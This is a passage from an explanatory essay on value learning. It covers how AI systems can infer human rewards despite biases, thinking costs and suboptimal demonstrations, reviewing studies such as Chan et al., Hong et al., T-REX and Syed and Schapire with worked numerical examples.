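Jarrett and colleagues first applied standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that both doctors reason perfectly. Under the true reward, a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times as bad as a correct one is good. The inferred ratios were 2.7 for the doctor who overreacts and 2.6 for the doctor who settles for less evidence. These estimates would mean that both doctors cared too little about mistakes, and they are too close to tell the doctors apart. When the researchers instead supplied the true reward and inferred the biases, they could distinguish the two doctors.

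Better information about the accuracy of the tests might help the doctor who overreacts, but not the one who already reads them correctly. Neither would learn anything from a lecture on the harm of wrong diagnoses, because both already value accuracy as much as they should.

The success depends on knowing the reward, which a value learner does not. The difficulty appears in Jarrett and colleagues' analysis of real doctors' decisions, including when to order brain scans, in the records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease. They chose the reward themselves, subtracting 1 point per scan and adding 2.5 for reaching more than 90 per cent certainty. Under this reward, doctors appeared less optimistic in interpreting evidence about women, patients over 75 and people with a gene that raises the risk of the disease. But doctors might have behaved similarly if they thought it more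 important to be certain about these patients, and a reward that is the same for everyone cannot represent that preference. Jarrett and colleagues present their estimates as describing behaviour "as if" it came from such biases, not as claims about what goes on in a doctor's head. They leave open how far data can identify the biases.

### Whether thinking costs count as values

Suppose an observer infers from his assumptions and experiments that the old-town shop is worth 8 to the shopper and that the thinking cost of finding it is 4. He still doesn't know whether those 4 points are part of what she values. The definition of resource rationality puts thinking costs in the same units as reward, so they are easy to combine. But the definition is meant to explain what people do, and a machine designed to help them needs to know what would be good for them.

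One reason to count the effort of thinking is that she feels it. Working out the route takes time and attention she could use for something else, and it may be unpleasant. If she plans the trip herself, the station shop gives her 5 points and the old-town shop only 4, so choosing the station shop is not a mistake. A machine that pushed her into searching the lanes would make her worse off.

If a machine finds the route, however, the old-town shop gives her the full 8. A learner that had counted the effort as part of the reward would value that shop at 4 and keep sending her to the station, so she would lose 3 points on every trip. Thinking costs are like a steep climb to a shop, which may put a shopper off going but is no reason to refuse her a lift.

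The hill comparison supports recording the value of the outcome separately from the cost of reaching it. The machine would then subtract only the cost of the thinking she will do herself. If she wants to check the machine's route before she trusts it, and checking has a cost of 1 point, the old-town shop is worth 7. This seems better than always subtracting the cost or never doing so.

The rule is also dangerous because a machine can use it to explain away people's choices. Without signs, the shopper switches at a bonus of 1 point, which shows only that v − c is 4. The old-town shop could be worth 8 with a thinking cost of 4, or 4 with no thinking cost. In the second case she prefers the station shop, and a machine that assumed a thinking cost of 4 would override that preference while trying to spare her effort. The larger the cost it assumes, the more easily it can override her choices on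 the grounds that she would choose differently if she thought harder. The machine should therefore have evidence that the cost is real, such as a change in her choice when the signs go up.

Some people also value the thinking itself. A traveller may enjoy planning a holiday, or want to understand and stand by her own decision. If working out the route through the lanes gives the shopper 2 points of pleasure instead of taking away 4, finding the old-town shop by herself is worth 10 points to her, while following the machine's directions is worth 8. The thinking is then part of her reward, and the machine should let her find the way herself.

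Separating thinking costs from rewards matters most when people neglect the future. Suppose a worker can take 10 points now or fill in a pension form that will bring her 15 points later, and she takes the 10. She may count later rewards at only 60 per cent, which makes the pension worth 9. Or she may value the future fully but find the form so hard that the effort cancels out 6 points, which also leaves 9. If a machine completes the form for her, she gains 5 points in the second case. In the first, she gets a pension she values less than the 10 points she gave up, unless she regards her impatience as a fault. Offering to complete the form and letting her choose again would help show which case applies.

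## Whether realistic human models improve inferred rewards

A learner that accounted for the time and effort that thinking takes would model the shopper more realistically than the Boltzmann-rational rule does. Researchers judge such models by how well they predict what a person does next, how closely the inferred reward matches her real one, and how well a machine serves her when it acts on that reward. A model can do well on one of these measures and still do badly on another.

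Suppose a commuter takes the back road because she has never considered the motorway, which is two minutes faster on average. An observer who concludes that she loves the back road will predict her route correctly every morning, but he has inferred the wrong reward, and a car that acted on it would keep her on the slower road. If a second observer wrongly concluded that she enjoys motorway driving for its own sake, a car that acted on that reward would still take the faster road.

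### Good predictions from a useless reward

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) measured both prediction and performance, using simulated people who moved around small grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The table covers a simulated person who planned perfectly. The first column shows how often each method predicted her moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The second shows how much reward a perfect planner collected by acting on the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum.

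| Method | Moves predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Planner and reward learned together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that predicted behaviour best earned only 2.6 per cent. It began with no assumptions about how people plan and adjusted a neural network and a reward together until they fitted the behaviour. Its score was the same for all twelve kinds of simulated person, which suggests that the network had learned to predict moves with little use of the reward, much like the planner that ignores rewards in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The exact planner's low accuracy matters less than it seems to, because several moves are often equally good and the reward does not determine which one a person takes.

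Gains in prediction, such as those from the latent inference budget model or from mixing planning depths, are therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward has improved.

### Why most of the evidence is simulated

To check an inferred reward, researchers need the true one, and real people cannot simply supply it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that experimenters who recorded people's behaviour would still have to infer what each person wanted from something the person did or said, using some assumption about her biases. If that assumption was wrong, a learner that made the same mistake would score better on the test.

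Experimenters can assign a goal or pay for results, as in the gem puzzles and the spider task. They can then compare the inferred reward with the one they set, although participants may also care about finishing early or avoiding boredom. This doesn't help test inferences about what people want in their own lives, which is what a value learner is meant to find.

Most researchers therefore simulate the person. They choose a reward and a planner, generate behaviour, and see whether a learner can recover the reward from it. The answer is exact, but it applies to real people only to the extent that they plan like the simulated person.

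### Biases built from Bellman's equation

Chan and colleagues created their simulated people by altering one part of Bellman's equation at a time:

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the maximum | Choose better actions more often, but not always | Boltzmann-rational errors |
| Probabilities of what happens next | Raise each to the power n and rescale | Illusion of control |
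| Probabilities of what happens next | Give more weight to good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Compress large amounts and enlarge losses | Loss aversion |
| Adding present and future reward | Count mainly the best moment | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | Discount more steeply, or stop after h steps | Short-sightedness |

With n = 2, for example, a commuter whose motorway is clear on 80 per cent of mornings would plan as if it were clear on 94 per cent.

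The first tests used 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The problems were small enough for the learner to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so any failure came from the behaviour or the assumed planner, not from approximation. The tests measured *log loss*, the average of −log P(true reward | behaviour), where lower is better. A learner that assigned equal probability to all 64 rewards would score ln 64, or 4.16.

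When the learner knew the exact bias, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which 30 steps of biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than 30 steps from a perfect planner. A strong optimism bias revealed the most. Many other settings made inference harder, and the simulations give no evidence that real people's biases lie at the helpful settings.

A second test, on a small frozen lake, shows how a planner's bias can help an observer infer rewards. One place on the lake is worth 4 points and a nearer one is worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner always detours around a hole to reach the 4, so an observer can't learn the nearer place's value from her route. Someone who plans only five steps ahead heads for the nearer place if it is worth 1, so an observer can infer its value from her route, even though she earns fewer points.

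Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A perfect planner always picks the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. With α = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the better option 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 point and 95 per cent of the time when it is 3. An observer who already knows α and has watched enough choices can work out the difference from these frequencies.

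### The merging task

Chan and colleagues also tested short-sightedness in a driving simulation. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, between two slower cars, while keeping up her speed. She plans with a receding horizon of 3, 5 or 7 steps. The learner is given her horizon and has to infer which of four weights she puts on speed.

| Horizon | Log loss | Similarity of inferred reward to true reward | Score when acting on inferred reward |
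|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver with the longest horizon revealed almost nothing about her reward, since the log loss was close to that of a blind guess among the four rewards (ln 4, or 1.386). She merged between the two cars whatever her reward. The drivers with shorter horizons did the same if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. If that difference split the four rewards into two pairs, the log loss would be ln 2, or 0.693. If it separated one reward from the other three, the log loss would be 0.824. The reported losses for these drivers are close to these values, so a short horizon seems to have revealed little more than which group the driver's reward belonged to.

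The last two columns come from a different method, which finds a single best reward. They again show that better reward recovery does not always mean better driving. The closest match to the true reward came from a horizon of 3, but the best driving came from a horizon of 5. Even the poor match at horizon 7 produced fairly good driving, on a scale where 1 is the best possible drive and 0 is continuing at constant speed.

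These results are less certain than those from the small problems. Exact inference was impossible here, so Chan and colleagues approximated it and had to invent a formula for how much a driver's behaviour varies. They tested the second method on only one true reward and started its search from that reward. Each simulation step lasted a tenth of a second, so even the longest horizon seems to have covered less than a second of driving. The task shows that the effect can occur outside small problems, but not how common it is.

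### Assuming the wrong planner

Chan and colleagues' other main finding is that a learner that treats a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could end up worse off than if it had kept its prior and ignored the person's behaviour. They found this in both the random problems and the driving task.

For example, if the commuter who has never considered the motorway takes the back road five times, an observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational rule becomes almost sure of the wrong reward, and the observer's log loss rises from 0.69 to 5.6. On the frozen lake, a person who looks at most four steps ahead may never notice the distant reward, and the learner then wrongly infers that the near one is worth almost as much to her.

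Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so this finding is mainly about the second outcome. A machine that is confidently wrong about the reward might still choose reasonable actions, as in the merging task.

The learner could avoid the damage with an imperfect model. In many cases, it did much better than the Boltzmann-rational learner when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It could even treat a person who plans only h steps ahead as one who discounts the future steeply, or the reverse. No discount factor reproduces a fixed horizon exactly, but using one to approximate the other led to much better inferred rewards than ignoring short-sightedness. The learner still needs a precise model to gain the extra information that a bias can provide.

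Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of a wrong horizon in another setting in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. Their robot infers a person's rewards from the state of the room she has been living in, without ever seeing her act. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of the floor, she probably cares about vases. The horizon T is both how far ahead she plans and how long she has been acting, so the experiment does not isolate planning depth.

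When the robot assumed too short a horizon, it learned little, since one or two actions could serve many goals. When it assumed too long a horizon, it still learned what to avoid, because a vase that stays intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice protects it, but it misjudged what she wanted done. If it finds two apples in her basket and assumes she had 100 steps to pick them, it infers that she hardly cares about apples.

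Even with the wrong horizon, the robot did about as well as it would have by following its original instructions alone. However, those instructions limited the damage, and a learner that relies only on inferred rewards would not have that protection. The rooms were also tiny grids with hand-written features. Shah and colleagues warn that real people make long plans in layers, so an observer who assumes too short a horizon might infer bad rewards.

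### Two theorems about small errors

Every model of a person is slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small model errors can cause large reward errors, but that under certain assumptions the reward errors stay small.

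They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real policy. This is the average of log(π*/π̃) over the actions she takes, where π* is the probability that she takes an action and π̃ is the probability the model assigns to it. If a diner chooses fish 80 per cent of the time and the model predicts 70 per cent, the divergence is 0.026.

The discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who diverges from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet for whom the learner gets the reward badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

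Suppose a man can set a dimmer switch anywhere between 0 and 1. An observer sees him choose exactly 1 and infers that he likes bright light, but the man actually likes dim light and greatly overrates a narrow range of settings next to 1. If that range is narrow enough, the overrating barely changes his overall behaviour, so the observer can have an almost perfect model of him and still infer the opposite of his real preference.

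The proof constructs the person to fit data already collected, placing small regions of the action space exactly where the observed actions lie. Such a person would almost never act within those regions, so an observer would have to be very unlucky to see these actions. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible person, but it does not show that ordinary biases cause such failures.

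The encouraging theorem covers the average over data sets:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ* stands for the true reward parameters, θ̃ for the inferred ones, and D for the average divergence in the states the person visits. The theorem assumes that only one setting of the parameters fits best. It also assumes *strong log-concavity*: plotted against the reward parameters, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps:

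1. The learner picks the θ̃ that gives the observed actions the highest average log-probability. Because the curve bends downwards, moving from θ̃ to θ* lowers this average by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
2. No model can give the person's actions a higher average log-probability than her own policy does. At θ*, the learner's model falls short of this ceiling by exactly D.
3. At θ̃ the model is still at or below the ceiling, so the drop in the first step cannot be larger than D.

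Suppose that for the diner the fish is really better by 0.85 and the model uses α = 1, which gives the predicted 70 per cent. She actually chooses fish 80 per cent of the time, so the learner infers a difference of 1.39, an error of 0.54. If differences can be as large as 3 in either direction, c is 0.045 and the theorem's upper bound on the error is 1.07.

The value of c is small here because a person who almost always picks the better option reveals little about how much better it is, so the bound weakens as people become more reliable. The same effect made perfect planners uninformative in the simulations of Chan and colleagues.

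Log-concavity can also fail when behaviour is ordinary. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. Log-concavity could easily fail in the same way for a person's route through a town, because raising the value of one shop may change which other shops are worth passing on the way.

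They also derive a bound on D for a person who discounts more steeply than the model assumes. The bound is correct but very loose. In one of their grids, with five actions and a top reward of 3, the bound is 1,200 when the model assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's real factor is 0.90, which is too large to be useful.

Hong and colleagues conclude that refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. Their theorem shows only that refinement lowers an upper bound on the reward error, so the error itself could still rise. The theorem also does not cover performance, and they point out that in some environments a tiny error in the reward causes a large loss.

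### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues then tested the relationship in grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner inferred the pad's position from how the player flew. With simulated biases, such as misjudging the engines or still learning the game, the error in the inferred position grew gradually with the divergence.

For the human test, the researchers recorded ten people and trained one network to imitate them all. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect flying would place the pad too close to the middle. The researchers then improved the learner's model in stages by mixing a near-perfect pilot with a growing share of the human-imitating network. The error in the inferred pad position fell as that share rose.

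This experiment is useful evidence because the game supplied a true answer and the mistakes were human. But the learner's model of people improved only by becoming more like the network that stood in for them. No theory of planning was involved, so the experiment doesn't show that a resource-rational model would match people closely enough to improve the inferred reward. The reward was also a single number, and the network modeled ten people as one.

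### Learning the planner from data

If researchers do not know which biases a person has, they might learn her planner from her behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in their grids. They gave a neural network 7,000 examples in which both the reward and the behaviour were known, then used it to infer the reward in 1,000 others. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate a perfect planner or a Boltzmann-rational one. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that each method earned:

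| Simulated person | Exact planner, assumes optimal | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, learned from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Short-sighted | 87.5% | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Short-sighted with random errors | 83.4% | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.7% | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9% | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

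Among the networks, learning the planner raised the average by about ten points over the Boltzmann assumption. But replacing an exact planner with a network lowered performance by 11 points when the person was optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning. Their table supports this for people who make no random errors. When people did make random errors, the exact planner often failed, apparently because it assumed almost none. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner that assumed the right amount of random error.

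In the most relevant case, a short-sighted person who makes no random errors, a realistic model made little difference to performance. A machine that assumed she was optimal earned slightly more reward than one that learned how she plans. Shah and colleagues suggest that a machine often needs to know only which square is best, and a person who ends up there reveals it even if she plans badly. This also helps explain why assuming the wrong planner looked so much worse in the study by Chan and colleagues, which scored the learner's belief about the whole reward function.

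The loss from using a network comes from a design published in 2016, and better learned planners should reduce it, but outside assumptions will still be needed. The version that learned the planner and reward together worked only when it started from a near-optimal planner, earning about 86 per cent on average, compared with 2.6 per cent without that start.

### Tests on human data in 2025 and 2026

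Recent work has added human data, but mostly to test predictions. Kim and colleagues found that letting planning depth vary improved predictions but barely changed the inferred rewards, and they had no true reward to check against. Their questionnaires came closest to an outside check. In street crossing, more anxious participants varied their inferred depth less, with a correlation of −0.30, but this fell to −0.23 and lost statistical significance after controlling for game scores. On the highway, more impulsive drivers changed depth more when a car was close ahead. These results concern the inferred planner, so they don't show whether the inferred rewards are accurate.

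Banerjee and colleagues found that no reward they fitted could reproduce the behavior of a driver who overlooked ice, but the driver was simulated. In a direct test, experimenters would set payoffs that the learner cannot see, estimate each person's limits from separate tasks, and compare how well the learner recovers the payoffs using different models of planning.

The same gap appears in research on learning from people's ratings and comparisons, where the person judges behaviour instead of producing it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves. Studies still commonly use simulated people. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) tested its method on simulated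 judges who made mistakes, gave too little weight to the end of what they saw, or forgot the beginning. Each fault lowered performance. These results show a need for better models of judges, but they don't show that such models would improve performance.

Some methods now adjust α for each judgement, using clicks, time spent or an estimate of difficulty. This could link errors to how hard the right answer is to find, which the Boltzmann-rational rule does not do. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems from human feedback, reports that the studies proposing these adjustments did not test whether they reduce the effect of cognitive biases.

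*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling imperfect people assume a person's policy stays fixed, although people's strategies in the spider task often changed with practice.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* also describes a small study in which eight people rated recorded behaviour. Learning from their ratings worked almost as well as learning from simulated ones. But people often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned nearly the same score in the task. The paper interprets this as a sign of preferences that the score leaves out. Inconsistent judgement could produce the same pattern, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

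## Whether surpassing human performance requires modelling human limits

A machine that learns only to imitate people will also imitate their mistakes. People often want a machine to do better than they would, such as a car that finds a faster route than its owner would. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a machine can surpass people in this way only if it has a model of how they go wrong.

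Christiano's *easy goal inference problem* is to work out roughly what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. These assumptions remove the practical difficulties, but Christiano still regarded the problem as far from solved. Armstrong and Mindermann later supported this view by proving that any reward can fit such a table.

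His argument comes down to three premises:

1. A learner that assumes people act optimally infers a reward under which their behaviour is already the best possible.
2. To do better by people's own standards, the learner must therefore count some of their behaviour as error.
3. To know which behaviour is error, it needs a model of their limits.

Christiano adds that better prediction cannot replace a model of mistakes, because a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her mistakes too. The bound of Hong and colleagues is compatible with this because it measures a model's accuracy given the person's true reward, which the learner does not know.

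### A lost queen

Suppose a chess player can take a pawn with her knight. If she does, her opponent gives check, she has to move her king, and the opponent takes her queen. With a pawn worth 1 point and a queen worth 9, taking the pawn leaves her 8 points worse off than a quiet move. Suppose she still takes the pawn. The table shows how her choice could be explained under each of three assumed planners. It also shows how likely each planner would be to take the pawn next time, either in a similar trap or in a simpler one where the opponent can take the queen at once.

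| Assumed planner | Explanation | Three-move trap | One-move trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | She wanted the pawn more than the queen | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann-rational, α = 0.5 | She slipped by chance | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Looks two moves past her own, slips 5% of the time | She did not see the third move | 95% | 5% |

Suppose she then meets ten traps of each kind and falls into nine of the deep ones and none of the shallow ones. This record is about 18,000 times as likely under the two-move planner as under the Boltzmann-rational rule, even with the best-fitting α. An optimal planner would not produce this record with any fixed value for the queen, because the player protects her queen from shallow traps but usually loses it to deep ones.

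The choice of planner also changes the inferred reward. With α fixed at 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational learner would infer from these 20 traps that she values her queen at 1.4 points. If three-quarters of the traps were deep and she fell into them at the rates in the last row, it would infer a value of about −0.9, meaning that she would prefer to lose her queen. An observer who models her as a two-move planner can infer that she wants to keep it. Similarly, the limited-search model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identified the goal of a player who had wasted her only key.

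Assuming an optimal planner is sometimes correct. A mother playing chess with her young daughter may lose her queen on purpose. She would probably leave it open to a one-move capture that the child could spot, so her record on shallow traps would distinguish her from a player who cannot see three moves ahead.

### Competent people with poor controls

The premise about optimal behaviour has an exception when a machine has options that the person lacked. Her behaviour may be the best available to her under a given reward, but the machine can still do better under the same reward.

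Li, Jain and colleagues (2025, *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*) studied people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. The joystick controls only some directions at a time, so the demonstrations are slow and jerky. The researchers assume that each person reaches the right goal and acts as well as the joystick allows. Their method scores each state in a demonstration by how close it is to the end. With a decay factor of 0.9 per step, a state ten steps from the goal scores 0.35 and a state two steps away scores 0.81. The robot earns reward for raising this score, whatever action it uses. When the robot tries its own path, it estimates the scores of unfamiliar states from the familiar ones before and after them.

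A real robot arm trained this way finished a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for one that copied the demonstrations. The method needs no theory of human error or description of the joystick's limits, but it assumes that only progress towards the goal matters. If someone moved a bowl of soup slowly to avoid spilling it, a robot that attributed the slowness to the joystick would move the bowl faster.

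### Errors that average out

Even a noise model, which is a crude model of human limits, can let a machine do somewhat better than the person it learns from. If a commuter takes the faster road on 73 per cent of mornings, a machine that applies the Boltzmann-rational rule infers that she prefers that road, and the machine then takes it every morning.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect without inferring any reward. They trained three neural networks to predict the next move in transcripts of online chess games, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. A setting called *temperature* controls how a network picks its moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move about as often as it predicts the players would, and near 0 it almost always plays the move it predicts is most common.

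Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, exact imitation cannot beat the best player in the data, because its expected result is the average of the players' results. Lowering the sampling temperature makes it possible to beat that player. At temperatures near 0, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, and Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of variety in its data.

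The improvement works like a majority vote. Suppose each player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and plays each of four bad moves 15 per cent of the time. A network that imitates the players exactly is right 40 per cent of the time, while one that always plays their most common move is right every time. But if 70 per cent of players fall into the three-move trap, the second network always falls into it. Voting removes mistakes that differ from person to person but makes shared mistakes more frequent, and players who all look two moves ahead will share many of their mistakes.

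### Knowing which outcomes are good

A learner can also surpass people if it knows something about their reward in advance. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) works out conditions for this in apprenticeship learning, which means learning how to act by watching an expert. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's totals on a list of features, such as speed and safety. This guaranteed that the machine would do neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

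Syed and Schapire assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that nobody knows the weights. They also assume that the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad, so it can define every feature so that more is better. The machine then chooses its behaviour ψ as if an opponent would pick the least favourable weights w:

v* = max over ψ, min over w of { w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E }

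Here μ(ψ) lists the machine's expected total for each feature and μ_E lists the expert's. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The machine's value is at least the expert's value plus v*, minus a small error that shrinks with more data and computation. v* is never below 0 because the machine could match the expert's totals.

For example, suppose one way of driving to work improves on a woman's usual drive by 0.1 in speed and 0.3 in safety. Another improves speed by 0.4 but reduces safety by 0.1. If the machine picks the first way on 71 per cent of days and the second on the rest, it gains an average of 0.19 in both speed and safety, so it beats her by that amount whatever weights she gives them.

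If the learner does not know whether speed is good or bad, it has to include both speed and slowness as features, and likewise both safety and danger. Every gain in speed is then a loss in slowness, and the opponent can put all the weight on slowness. The best the learner can guarantee is v* = 0, which brings it back to imitation.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simple driving simulator. One "bad" expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. The policy learned from this expert drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. A policy learned without an expert got exactly the same results, so the improvement over the bad expert seems to have come from information about which features were good.

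This shows that a learner can outperform people without a model of how they think, by using a fixed assumption about what they want more of. On a fairground dodgem track, where drivers want to hit other cars, the same learner would correct deliberate collisions as if they were mistakes.

### Limits on how much people lose

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also avoid modelling behaviour. For each person, their learner receives only an upper limit on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible. It keeps every reward consistent with all these limits. If a commuter always takes the motorway and her limit is two minutes' worth of reward, the learner rejects any reward that makes the back road better by more than that. Each additional person can rule out more rewards.

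The remaining rewards can provably come close to the ones that would make truly optimal behaviour the best choice, even if nobody in the data is nearly optimal. In some constructed cases, learners based on noise or rankings stay wrong by a fixed amount while the new method's error becomes as small as one likes. The proof for people who are far from optimal makes the demanding assumption that, for every badly wrong reward, there is someone whose behaviour exposes it and whose stated limit is close to her real shortfall.

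The chess player shows why loose limits do not help much. Taking the pawn loses her 8 points, so any limit that applies to all her decisions must allow a loss of at least 8. If we apply that limit to each decision separately, her behaviour in both kinds of trap fits any value of the queen from −7 to 9. If we add a simple model of her limits, that she plays well when the threat is one move deep, the range narrows to between 1 and 9.

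### Rankings and judgements

A chess player who could not foresee losing her queen still knows it was bad as soon as it happens. People may be better at judging results than at producing them. If so, a machine could use their judgements to identify which of their actions were mistakes.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents an early example, a method called T-REX. T-REX learns a reward that gives higher totals to higher-ranked demonstrations, then trains a program to maximise that reward. The program may perform well beyond the best demonstration. If a commuter ranks drives of 35, 31 and 28 minutes from worst to best, T-REX can infer that a 20-minute drive would be better still.

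The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero, it scored 0, against 13,235. With demonstrations from human novices, again ranked by true score, it beat the best one in three of five games.

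A ranking shows only which direction is better within the range that people have seen. Someone who prefers three grams of salt in their soup to two, and two to one, would not enjoy 20. In the game Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800, by repeating a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The learned reward did not match the real scores well, so this success was partly luck.

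Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved that a machine will do better than its demonstrator if

best possible value − demonstrator's value > ε_Φ + 2e / (1 − γ)

In this condition, e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, γ is the discount factor, and ε_Φ measures how far the machine's feature totals are from those of the best policy. If e is 0.05, γ is 0.9 and ε_Φ is 0.5, the demonstrator has to fall short of the best policy by more than 1.5 points. A machine with a rough reward can therefore beat a poor demonstrator, but it needs an accurate reward to beat a good one. The theorem does not provide a method for learning an accurate reward.

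D-REX ranks behaviour without human judges. It imitates the demonstrator, adds more and more random actions, and assumes that behaviour gets worse as randomness increases. This assumption fails for the chess player. A program that imitates her takes the pawn in 95 per cent of deep traps. With random moves mixed in, it takes the pawn less often, so in those positions D-REX would learn that the losing line is better.

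Human judgement is also limited. In the T-REX study, online workers judged which of two game videos showed better play, and their majority answers agreed with the true scores only 63 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game. The method still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games, which suggests that it can tolerate many scattered errors. Systematic errors are harder to correct. If the chess player watched a clip that ended two moves after she took the pawn, she would see herself a pawn ahead and rate the move highly. Whoever chooses the clip has to make it long enough to show the loss, and the length needed depends on how far ahead she can see.

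Christiano thinks a simple model of human error may be enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The results of a city plan take decades to appear, and no resident sees all of them.

### People who are still improving

An observer might also use the fact that people get better with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an observer watching a person who is still finding out what works. In one version, the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average loss compared with always taking the best single action shrinks towards zero.

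The observer can then find the human's best action simply by copying her last one. If each morning's reward lies between 0 and 1 and a commuter loses 12 points in total while she learns which road is best, an observer that takes the road she took the day before loses at most 13. The observer eventually performs well without modelling her limits, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best road before she does.

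The observer also cannot learn how much a commuter values the alternatives to her usual road. If she takes the motorway every morning, she has no regret whether the motorway is the only good road or all the roads are equally good. Whatever the observer guesses, its total error can grow in proportion to the number of mornings.

The observer can learn more from someone who keeps making Boltzmann-rational errors while her estimates of the rewards approach the truth, because how often she makes these errors reveals differences in value. In both versions, however, her mistakes must eventually disappear or become pure noise. The mistakes of a chess player who never learns to look three moves ahead do neither. The paper leaves this kind of bounded rationality to future work.

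A person's improvement over time can also indicate what it would mean to do better than they have so far. In another test of T-REX, Brown and colleagues ordered demonstrations by when a learning program had produced them, instead of by score. On three simulated robots, this worked about as well as true rankings in most cases. The method assumes that later behaviour is better by the learner's own standards. That assumption fails for a smoker who goes from one cigarette a day to 20 but wishes she had never started.

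### Tasks with an independent test

Some machines surpass people without learning from human judgement. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* attributes much of the progress in reinforcement learning to clear rewards, such as winning or losing a game. A chess program can find a three-move trap without knowing why people miss it. Mathematics has a similarly clear test of success, since a computer can check every step of a formal proof. By 2026, AI systems could outdo experts on some mathematical problems without a model of how mathematicians go wrong.

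These successes show that a system can surpass people without a model of their limits. They don't settle whether a system that learns human values needs such a model, because these systems were given a test of success, whereas a value learner has to infer the reward. A chess program that finds how to save the mother's queen doesn't help her decide whether to let her daughter win, and checking that a theorem follows from its assumptions doesn't establish whether anyone needed it.

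Judgments about values can't be tested independently of what people want, and the evidence about what they want comes from the same people whose mistakes are in question. Many tasks involve both values and facts that can be checked independently. A car can measure how long each route takes without modelling its owner's mind, but whether a view of the river is worth five extra minutes depends on her preferences. Her past choices are imperfect evidence of those preferences because she may not have considered every route.

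### The claim that survives

One of the three premises, that a learner needs a model of human limits, is too strong. The learner does need some information beyond the behaviour itself to separate mistakes from preferences. This may be whether more or less of each feature is better, a ranking of results, a limit on how much people lose through mistakes, or an independent test. Where mistakes are scattered, it can even be enough to assume that common choices are better than rare ones.

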